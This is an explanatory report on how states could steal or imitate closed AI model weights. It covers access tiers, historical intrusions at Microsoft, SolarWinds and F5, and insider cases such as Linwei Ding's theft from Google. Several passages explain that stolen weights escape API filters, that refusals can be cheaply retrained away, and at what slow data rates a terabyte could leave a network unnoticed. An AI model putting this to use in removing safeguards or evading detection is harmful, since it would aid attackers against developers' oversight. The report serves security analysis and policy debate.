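# State theft of AI model weights and the security case for restricting their release

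## What are model weights, and what does a state gain by holding them?

Model weights are the numbers set during the training of an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple processing units joined in layers. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input, such as a question, a photograph or a page of code. Claude and ChatGPT, made by the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, run on networks of this kind. Almost everything these products can do depends on their weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

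Governments have reasons to want a copy of the most capable models' weights. People use these models to write software, look for security flaws, work on mathematical problems and read documents in bulk, tasks that make up a good part of an intelligence service's work. Some developers publish their weights, and any government can download them. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model over a network. A state that wants a private model has to steal the weights, by breaking in or with an insider's help, or train an imitation. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about what the possibility of theft or imitation implies for the release of weights.

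### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers produce a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm then runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computing power and more human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and train it to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs.

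Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That money pays for finding the right values for the model's weights, which are numbers stored in an ordinary computer file. Developers of closed models rarely disclose how many weights they have, but the largest published models have about one trillion. At one byte per weight, a model that size takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two and a quarter hours. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

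### Degrees of access

Developers can let outsiders near a model without giving them the weights, and most of the argument over release concerns how far to go. From the closest holding to the loosest, the degrees are:

1. Internal use only. The developer's staff run the model on machines that the company owns or rents, and the public may not know that it exists.
2. Use over a network. Customers send requests through a website or through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. The model runs on machines under the developer's control, and only the answers leave.
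3. Copies for hosts or partners. The developer places the weights with a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers, or with a government or research partner. Somebody else's staff and security now protect a copy too.
4. Open download. The developer posts the file and anyone may take it. People call the result an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stronger term, since it also covers such things as the source code and training data, though there is no agreement on exactly which parts a developer must publish to earn it.

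A developer can withdraw any of the first three. It can close a customer's account, and it can at least demand that a partner delete its copy. But it cannot undo publication, because it has no way to find the people who downloaded the file. A thief is in nearly the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, except that nobody else gets the file unless the thief passes it on.

### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

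Someone who holds a model's weights can escape both kinds of safeguard that an API customer meets. The filters around the model are separate software on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the weights. The refusals that developers instil in post-training do come with the weights, but the holder can remove them with more post-training, which costs far less than pre-training. Researchers have repeatedly done this to published models with small amounts of data and computing power. *חשש בארה"ב*, a December 2026 article in the Israeli outlet ynet about Chinese hacking, says that a thief could run a model without *some* of its safety mechanisms. If the developer removed dangerous material from the data before pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues note that some teams try to do, that protection survives theft, and the holder has to supply the missing knowledge.

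Besides retraining the model to remove refusals, a state can train it on its own classified files, on the manuals and source code of a system it means to attack, or on text in a language the developer neglected. Some developers sell limited retraining through their APIs, but the customer has to hand over the training data, and a ministry of defence is unlikely to send its secrets to a foreign company.

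A state that runs a model in its own data centre can keep its requests private from the developer. Requests to an API pass through the developer's machines, where its staff can inspect them. AI companies have reported that state-linked groups use their tools in cyberattacks, and they know this largely because they can see the requests. Requests may also reveal what a state knows and what it is after.

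A state that holds the weights can also keep using the model, because the developer can't suspend its account, raise the price, withdraw an old version or add better safeguards later. This alone may be valuable to a government planning for possible sanctions or war.

### What the file does not supply

A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model. Light use takes only a few. The one-terabyte model above would fit in the memory of eight data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each, which can be housed in a single server. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once for a research programme, takes data centres. The need for chips has also grown. Bengio and colleagues report that many of the latest gains come from "reasoning" systems, which use more computing power on every request because they generate long intermediate steps before they answer. A state short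 of advanced chips could therefore run a stolen model only on a small scale.

Software is a smaller obstacle. The weights are useless without code that arranges them in the right structure and spreads the work over many chips, so a thief who takes only the weights must also write or steal that code. Products such as ChatGPT also combine several models with search, tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. A country with its own AI industry could probably rebuild most of this, but a country without one would find it harder.

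The weights file holds the result of its developers' choices about data, training methods and failed experiments, but not the know-how behind those choices, which anyone building the next model would need. The thief can go on training the stolen model, or train others on its outputs, but gets no updates. How fast the copy loses its value depends on the pace of the field, which has been quick. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A state that stole a leading model at the start of that period would have been well behind by the end of it, unless it had also stolen a newer one.

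How much a state gains from stealing model weights depends heavily on what it wants them for. An intelligence service with a few hundred hard problems and one good server room gets a lot from a single copy. A government that hopes to raise the productivity of a whole economy gets much less, because it would still lack chips and later versions of the model.

### The routes to a capability

A state can obtain a model's capabilities in four ways. It can download the weights if the developer has published them. It can steal them by hacking the developer, or a host or partner that holds a copy. It can get them through an insider, such as an employee, contractor or cloud company technician with legitimate access to the systems or premises. Or it can imitate the model without the weights, through its own research or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

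Hacking and insider theft are the routes that a developer's security can close, but the leading companies do not appear to have closed them. The Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three on a five-level security scale from the American research organisation RAND. According to the Greek outlet Protothema, that rating implies that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain open to espionage by technically advanced states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah, and ynet adds that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models.

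### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Two days before that report, the American government gave an unusually concrete indication of what a stolen model might be used for. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers as well as today's machines. The NSA had urged the move for years because of quantum computers. It now also cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had privately disclosed and which it described as part of a "significant threat".

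*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, sets this beside a joint statement that the NSA issued on the same day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in the trade outlet ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, says the two statements address different questions. This is a better reading than that of some of the press, which took them for a quarrel between agencies. Nobody claims to be able to read the world's encrypted traffic now, but spies already collect it in the hope of decrypting it later. A secret that has to last twenty years is therefore at risk if a method of decrypting it arrives within five years.

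On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

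The public knows little more than that. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, warns against confusing the secret findings with Anthropic's work, published on 30 November, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards. An American official made the same distinction to the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside experts suspect the findings concern 256-bit elliptic curves, a method used across much of the web. One inferred this from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance, and another heard it from a source he trusts. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it, and the NSA did not claim in its guidance that anyone had broken those algorithms.

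Even with so much missing, the case shows what is at stake in a theft. The models were at the first degree of access, internal use only, so a foreign service could not have used them through a download or an API account. A thief could steal the findings, which might fit in a short document. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises that danger. A thief could also steal the weights and use them to look for more weaknesses of the same kind. Both companies say they are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop people from using them to develop new attacks on common encryption. Those safeguards restrict customers and staff, but they would not stop a state that had the weights and could retrain the model.

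It is hard to judge how much such a state could do with the weights alone, because the companies have not disclosed how much computing power or expert guidance the discoveries needed. But the opportunity would last a while. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, while an executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to move theirs. Upgrading also won't protect traffic that a foreign service has already recorded.

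### Two opposed inferences

People cite the danger of theft as a reason both for and against restricting release, and Anthropic and OpenAI's statement of 5 December includes elements of both arguments. The companies report that they have tightened security around their most capable models. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they note that other countries have laboratories too.

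One view is that developers should hold weights closely because states can steal them. On this view, each additional copy, host and employee with access gives a thief another chance, and publishing the weights makes theft unnecessary. Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies must secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

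States can steal model weights, so withholding them achieves little. If a capable rival will get the model anyway, by theft or imitation, secrecy mainly keeps it from people who would never have stolen it, including researchers and smaller countries that might have used it to defend themselves.

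## What have state-linked hackers taken from software, cloud and AI companies?

Hackers working for Russia and China have taken email, source code, a signing key and notes on unfixed security flaws from American technology companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that these hackers have taken the weights of a closed model. People who expect such a theft base their view mostly on break-ins at software and cloud companies, because AI companies have disclosed little about their own break-ins.

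Victims of espionage rarely publish much, so most of the evidence comes from a few well-investigated cases. The fullest accounts are *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and security executives that the Department of Homeland Security set up to study major breaches. Microsoft, a victim in three of the five cases below, has also published its own findings.

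| Intrusion | Whom investigators blamed | Way in | How long it lasted | What the hackers took | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (public in December 2020) | Russia's foreign intelligence service | A back door in SolarWinds' own software updates | From January 2019 or earlier until late 2020 | Information from fewer than 100 customers, federal agencies among them; some Microsoft source code | A security company that was also a victim |
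| Storm-0558 at Microsoft (2023) | A group tied to the Chinese government | Forged login tokens, made with a stolen signing key | At least six weeks in the mailboxes; perhaps in Microsoft's network since 2021 | The key; mail from 22 organisations, including about 60,000 State Department emails | The State Department, a customer |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft (2023–24) | A Russian state-sponsored group | A guessed password on an old test account | From November 2023, with new attempts still under way in March 2024 | Email of senior leaders, security and legal staff; some source code | Microsoft |
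| F5 (2025) | A state that F5 did not name; press reports named China | Not disclosed | A year or more, according to press reports | Source code, notes on unfixed flaws, some customers' settings | F5, which did not say how |
| Notepad++ (public in February 2026) | Probably a Chinese state group, according to outside researchers | The program's web-hosting company | June to December 2025 | Unknown; the hackers sent malicious updates to selected users | Outside researchers |

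### Back doors in other people's products

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. By January 2019 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had broken into the company's systems. Its hackers first inserted test code into Orion. From February 2020 they added a back door to one of the program's files, which SolarWinds unknowingly shipped to customers in updates between late March and early June. The back door stayed idle on each customer's machine for about two weeks, then contacted servers controlled by the hackers, who chose which customers' networks to enter.

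SolarWinds estimated, according to GAO, that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the bad update and that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official said the victims included nine federal agencies. Choosing so few targets made the hackers harder to notice, and they went undetected until November 2020, when the security company FireEye found the back door while investigating a break-in at its own offices. Agencies then struggled to work out what had happened because some had kept far fewer records than others. GAO warned that the hackers might still have hidden ways back into some networks.

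Microsoft was one of the customers whose systems they entered. Microsoft (2021) found that they first opened a file in one of its source-code repositories in late November 2020 and were still trying to regain access in early January, after the company had locked them out. Mostly they viewed individual files they had found by searching. From a few repositories they downloaded code for parts of the cloud service Azure, the device-management product Intune and the email server Exchange. Their search terms suggest that they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Microsoft forbids that practice, and it found no working credentials in the repositories. It also found no evidence that the hackers had reached production services, the machines that do the work for customers. A first-rate intelligence service therefore took some of Microsoft's source code but apparently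 did not reach the kind of machines on which an AI company has to keep its weights.

In February 2026, a much smaller software maker disclosed a similar attack. Don Ho, who develops Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, said attackers had broken into his web-hosting company's systems in June 2025 and kept some access until December. They diverted update requests from certain users to their own servers, which sent back malicious software. How many users they reached, and what they took from them, is not public. Engineers at AI companies install many small programs like this one, and each gives attackers a way in that the company's own security staff do not control.

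### A key to any mailbox

The theft of a Microsoft signing key most resembles a theft of model weights in how closely the owner was supposed to guard what was stolen. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company issues a token, a sort of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the key can therefore create tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

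A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators tie to the Chinese government, got hold of a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key still worked because Microsoft had put off retiring it in March 2021 as planned. It was meant for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's authentication system let it open business and government accounts too. In May and June 2023 the group read the mail of more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

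The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that monitored a log of every access to the department's mailboxes. The department had that log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and did not realise until 26 June that they were forging tokens.

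How the hackers got the key remains unknown, and Microsoft still could not explain it when the Board finished its review. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who had copied the key when it was made and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said, without proof, that the key had probably been in the record of a system crash, which staff had moved to a part of the network connected to the internet. The Record reports that the Board met Microsoft several times to press for a correction, which the company published only in March 2024. According to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), the mailbox records went back only 30 days, so it is impossible to tell whether the intrusion began on 15 May 2023 or earlier. Duo's *CSRB Microsoft Should Refocus on Security After Cloud Intrusion* notes that the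 operation may have started as early as 2021, when the group compromised a device. The Board criticised Microsoft for letting an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to the corporate network that year.

Storm-0558 had sought secrets of this sort for years. Security companies link it to the 2011 theft of the codes behind RSA's SecurID login tokens, which tens of millions of people used, and to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against more than two dozen companies, including Google.

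The Microsoft intrusion may not be representative of other companies. The Board judged it preventable, partly because other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and it considered Microsoft's security culture inadequate. But Microsoft had been defending against state hackers for well over a decade, and it still could not say how it had lost one of its most sensitive secrets.

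### From email to source code

Midnight Blizzard, also known as Nobelium, is the Russian state-sponsored group that Microsoft holds responsible for the SolarWinds operation. It broke into Microsoft again in late 2023. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*, the group is thought to have used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts until one works. The account it got into was an old one that Microsoft had used for testing. The attack had been running since November, according to Maruccia's *Russian state-sponsored hackers compromised Microsoft source code repositories*, and Microsoft's security team detected it on 12 January 2024.

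From the test account the hackers reached the mailboxes of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about their group, Midnight Blizzard. In January, a week after detecting them, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems, and was still trying to get into others. The January statement need not have been dishonest, since it covered only what Microsoft had found to date. But a company's early assurance that it has found no sign of access to its most valuable systems is less reassuring than it sounds, because the hackers may still be using what they took first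 to get further in.

The hackers found information in stolen email that helped them reach source code. Stealing email is very different from stealing model weights, but it can be an early step towards it. Messages between engineers at an AI company are likely to mention which machines hold which model, who has access to them and what is currently broken.

F5, based in Seattle, sells devices that sit between an organisation's servers and the internet, spreading the load and inspecting traffic. In October 2025 it told investors that a nation-state hacker had kept long-term access to its systems, including the environment where its engineers develop its main product line, BIG-IP. The hacker had downloaded some of the BIG-IP source code and notes on security flaws that F5 had found but not yet fixed. F5 had discovered the break-in in August, and the Justice Department had allowed it to delay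 the announcement. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been inside for at least a year and that people familiar with the investigation blamed China. On the day of the announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to find and update their F5 devices.

An earlier Chinese campaign had shown why a list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing. From January 2021, hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security used flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, or had not yet fixed, to break into Exchange servers that organisations ran on their own premises. GAO notes that the hackers left small programs on those servers that let them return even after the owners had installed the fix.

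In these cases the hackers mainly sought things that would help them break into other systems, such as keys, passwords, security flaws and access to suppliers. Model weights don't themselves give access to other systems. How far that protects AI companies depends on what the model can do. An intelligence service had little professional use for the weights of a 2022 chatbot, but a model that finds security flaws would be useful to the hackers who broke into Microsoft and F5.

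### What has happened at AI companies

The best-known intrusion at an AI company was probably not the work of a state. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

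That belief is hard to check from outside, and the company had not asked law enforcement to check it. The case is weak evidence about state hackers, but it shows that a serious break-in at a leading AI company can stay out of the news for over a year. The company considered this one serious enough to tell its whole staff and the board, and it became public because people who knew of it talked to a newspaper.

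In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described a campaign that was more plainly espionage. Fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, had received emails from a sender who claimed to need help with an AI tool. The small number of targets is telling, because criminals who want money send such emails by the thousand. The attached archive contained SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer and is derived from one long popular with Chinese-speaking hackers. Proofpoint did not attribute the campaign to a government, though it thought the likely aim was to obtain non-public information about generative AI. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of being based in China, had sent similar emails to its employees' personal and work addresses. OpenAI wrote that its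 filters had stopped the messages before they reached the work inboxes, and it considered the attempt a failure.

A more alarming claim comes from Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that has advised the State Department. In an April 2025 report on the security of advanced AI projects, its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre. They named neither the company nor the attackers, and did not say whether the stolen property included weights. No victim has come forward. The claim is plausible, but it can't currently be verified, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often such thefts succeed.

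Employees have also taken AI secrets. The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Weights have leaked before, but the known leaks, such as that of Meta's first LLaMA models in 2023, began with someone who had permission to have the files.

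A year later nothing public has overturned the finding, and the Financial Times' report of December 2026 described weak defences rather than a theft. Officials and former officials talk mostly about intentions. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that in July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and should put more resources into protecting AI companies. This testimony was about attempts, but a witness who knew of a successful theft from classified work could not have disclosed it in an open hearing.

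In late April 2026, a group of US senators sent identical letters to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. They asked whether each company currently believed it could robustly secure its model weights, and included several questions about insiders and staff vetting (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The deadline for answers in the published letter is 26 May, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives it as 20 May. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to five companies on 30 September, and none appears to have answered him publicly by early December.

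Little follows from that. A company can answer a legislator in private, lawyers advise against publishing a list of one's weak points, and a letter from a single member of the minority party does not compel a reply. Democrats will be able to compel answers from January, when they take over the House and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) is tracking promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies, among other targets. A company under subpoena would have to say whether it has ever found signs that someone copied its weights, though it could ask to do so in private.

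### How far the cases carry over to weights

State hackers got into Microsoft repeatedly and had access to F5 for about a year. AI companies are younger, and their defences are probably no better. Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against the most advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The argument that a state can therefore get the weights it wants also assumes that hackers who get in can get the weights out, which is doubtful.

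The usual objection to comparing these thefts with the theft of model weights is that weights are much larger. Hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which would total six gigabytes at a generous 100 kilobytes each. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is roughly 170 times the size of the emails and hundreds of millions of times the size of the key. None of the hackers in the table is known to have moved that much data out of a victim's network.

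The objection is weaker than it looks because the hackers had so much time. To move a terabyte in six weeks, the shortest stay the Board could establish for Storm-0558, a thief has to send about 275 kilobytes a second, about the rate of one high-definition video call. Over a year, the reported length of the stay at F5, the rate falls to 32 kilobytes a second. Traffic on that scale is easy to miss in the output of an ordinary office network.

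But a slow leak can stand out more on machines that hold weights than on an ordinary office network, if the developer watches or caps the data leaving them. A server that runs a chatbot sends out text, which takes up very little data, and a research cluster has little reason to send anything to an unfamiliar address. An interrupted theft may also yield nothing, because half a set of weights is close to worthless, whereas each stolen email is useful on its own. A thief who copies the weights slowly enough to avoid detection gets the model late, and after a year the developer has probably replaced it.

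A better objection is that a developer can keep weights in far fewer places than email and source code, which are kept on corporate networks where thousands of employees read and change them every day. In two of the cases above, investigators found that hackers had got well into a company without reaching its core systems. The SolarWinds intruders did not reach Microsoft's production services, as far as the company could tell, and the hacker in OpenAI's forum did not reach the systems that hold its models.

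The other cases suggest the opposite. The SVR altered SolarWinds' own product, so its hackers had reached the company's core despite any separation meant to protect it. Microsoft's signing key was the sort of secret that cloud companies guard most closely, yet it was stolen by a route that nobody has found. F5 may be the closest parallel, because the hackers there were inside the environment where engineers work on the product. AI researchers load, retrain, test and copy weights in the same kind of environment, so a research copy is harder to isolate than the copy that serves customers. A state that could not reach the customer-serving copy might target a research copy instead.

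The cases are good evidence that a capable state can get inside a leading AI company and stay for months, and fair evidence that it could reach the weights there. They provide almost no evidence about whether it could copy out a terabyte unnoticed, which is the part of the operation where a defender can do the most.

The table includes only intrusions that somebody detected, so it leaves out the most skilful. It also leaves out failed attacks, such as the emails that OpenAI's filters stopped, because companies seldom announce them. Estimating how likely a theft of weights is would require the number of serious attempts as well as the number of successes, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows either. Anyone who cites these cases as evidence of a high or low success rate is therefore guessing.

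### What the absence of known thefts is worth

How much comfort should anyone take from the fact that no theft of weights has come to light? It depends on how likely a theft would have been to come to light. Let p be the chance that somebody gave, before looking at the public record, to at least one state having stolen a leading model's weights. Let d be the chance that such a theft, had it happened, would be public by now. After learning that the record is empty, that person should lower the estimate to

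p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the initial estimate of the probability that a state has stolen model weights is 30 percent. If four in five such thefts would be public by now, the lack of any publicly known case lowers the estimate to 8 percent. If only one in five would be, the estimate falls only to 26 percent. People who find the lack of known cases reassuring and people who do not mostly disagree about how likely a theft is to become public.

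There are good reasons to think d is low. Customers noticed the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions in the table because the hackers used what they had stolen against them. FireEye found the SolarWinds back door after the hackers used it on FireEye, and the State Department caught Storm-0558 because the group was reading the department's mail. A state that steals weights uses them on its own machines, so no customer of the AI company sees anything odd, and the original file is still where it was. Only the developer, its cloud host or a friendly intelligence service could notice, and the first two would have to do so during the copying or from logs they had kept long enough. Microsoft's logs did not go back far enough to date a theft of email.

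Even a detected theft becomes public only if someone discloses it. OpenAI did not announce the breach of its internal forum. F5, a listed company, announced its breach two months after it found the hackers, and the government had approved the delay. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief would have a strong reason to say nothing, since an announcement might expose its source.

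A state might, however, give stolen weights to a company that sold a product built on them. Outsiders could then compare the product's answers with the original model's and might recognise it. Several years of worry about Chinese theft have given many people a motive to make that comparison, and no convincing match has become public. This is evidence against theft for commercial use, but not against theft by an intelligence service that runs the model on a single server.

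Even thefts that become public can stay secret for months or years. The public learned of the SolarWinds operation almost two years after it began, of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after, and of Midnight Blizzard's attack within about two months. Suppose, optimistically, that every theft of weights becomes public exactly 18 months after it happens. An empty record in December 2026 would then rule out any theft before June 2025 but would be no evidence about the 18 months since. If a state has a one percent chance each month of stealing weights (the theft hazard), the probability that it has done so in those 18 months is 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17 percent. At three percent a month it is 42 percent. These hazards are illustrations, because the cases above are too few and too unlike a theft of weights to estimate the real one.

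The lack of public reports of theft is therefore better evidence about older models, because a theft of one would probably have surfaced by now. Those models have since lost most of their value to a thief, and the lack of reports is almost no evidence about the models a state would most want now.

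## Why are insiders so hard to guard against?

An AI company can't lock everybody away from its model weights, because engineers have to run code on the machines that hold them to train, test, repair and serve the model. A hacker has to break in, avoid setting off alarms and find the file, while an insider already has a working login, knows where the file is, and may know which alarms exist because he helped install them.

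Security teams catch many hackers by noticing something unusual, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine. An insider logs in from his usual machine at his usual hour. The theft itself may be something he does every week for his job, such as copying a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from one storage system to another, so there is little evidence that his purpose is different this time.

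### Kinds of insider

Some insiders steal for themselves, to impress a new employer or start a company. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server before he left. According to the Justice Department, the judge who sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020 called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski the following January. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. Passwords don't stop employees who are authorized to use them. When an insider steals for himself, counter-intelligence officers have no foreign contact to spot, but a state can still get what he took by funding his company.

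An employee recruited by a state has the same access as any other insider, and more help. Intelligence officers can advise him on avoiding attention and wait months for a good moment. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had rewarded him with money and a luxury watch for information about users who criticised its government. A state can also coerce an employee by threatening relatives who live within its reach, so even someone without debts or grievances may give in.

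A planted hire takes the job in order to steal. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that a new remote software engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 caught him within hours of his getting a company laptop, because he immediately loaded malicious software onto it. A more patient agent would have done the job well for a year before trying anything.

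Careless insiders mean no harm, so vetting and monitoring won't reveal a motive or preparations for theft. A hacker who exploits their mistakes appears in the company's systems as a trusted employee. In 2022, only four engineers at the password-storage company LastPass held the keys to its customers' backups. Hackers broke into one engineer's home computer through an outdated media program, captured his master password and copied the backups.

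Insiders also include the staff of hosts and suppliers. Many AI developers rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose technicians and administrators work near the weights but are neither chosen nor vetted by the developer. Some have physical access to the machines, which lets them bypass defences designed to stop remote attackers. If one of them steals the weights, the evidence may be in records that belong to the host.

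### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about them. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 such files to a personal account on Google's cloud service between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

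He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection.

Google had most of the controls that security consultants recommend. It had guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins and training on trade secrets, and only employees who needed the documents for their work could open them. Software and analysts looked for suspicious activity. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while his account logged in from another, Google's system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also limited the network access of employees travelling in China. But Ding needed the documents for his work, and on three days in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the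 office while Ding was in China.

Within a month of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job with Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company that offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing the supercomputers that train AI models. He did not tell Google about his dealings with either company. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said it needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

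Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when it detected that he had uploaded more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed an affidavit saying that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the 1,000 earlier files. He must have taken more after signing it, because according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

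He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google found the uploads only after that, when it locked his laptop and searched its logs of his network activity. He had made the first upload 19 months earlier.

Ding did not take model weights. The seven categories of secrets in the indictment cover the design of Google's chips and of the machines that hold them, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone who stole a weights file would still need this know-how. Ding also couldn't have taken weights the same way, because he pasted the secrets into a note-taking program, which can't be done with a terabyte of numbers. The case is strong evidence that an insider can remove valuable AI secrets unnoticed, but much weaker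 evidence that an insider could remove weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never did what he apparently planned to do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he wrote that the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The most direct evidence of a link to the state, Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, dates from December 2023, seven months after the main uploads ended.

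On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release, a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". A month earlier he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The second description is more worrying for Google, because it implies that Google took a year and a half to notice even a feeble theft.

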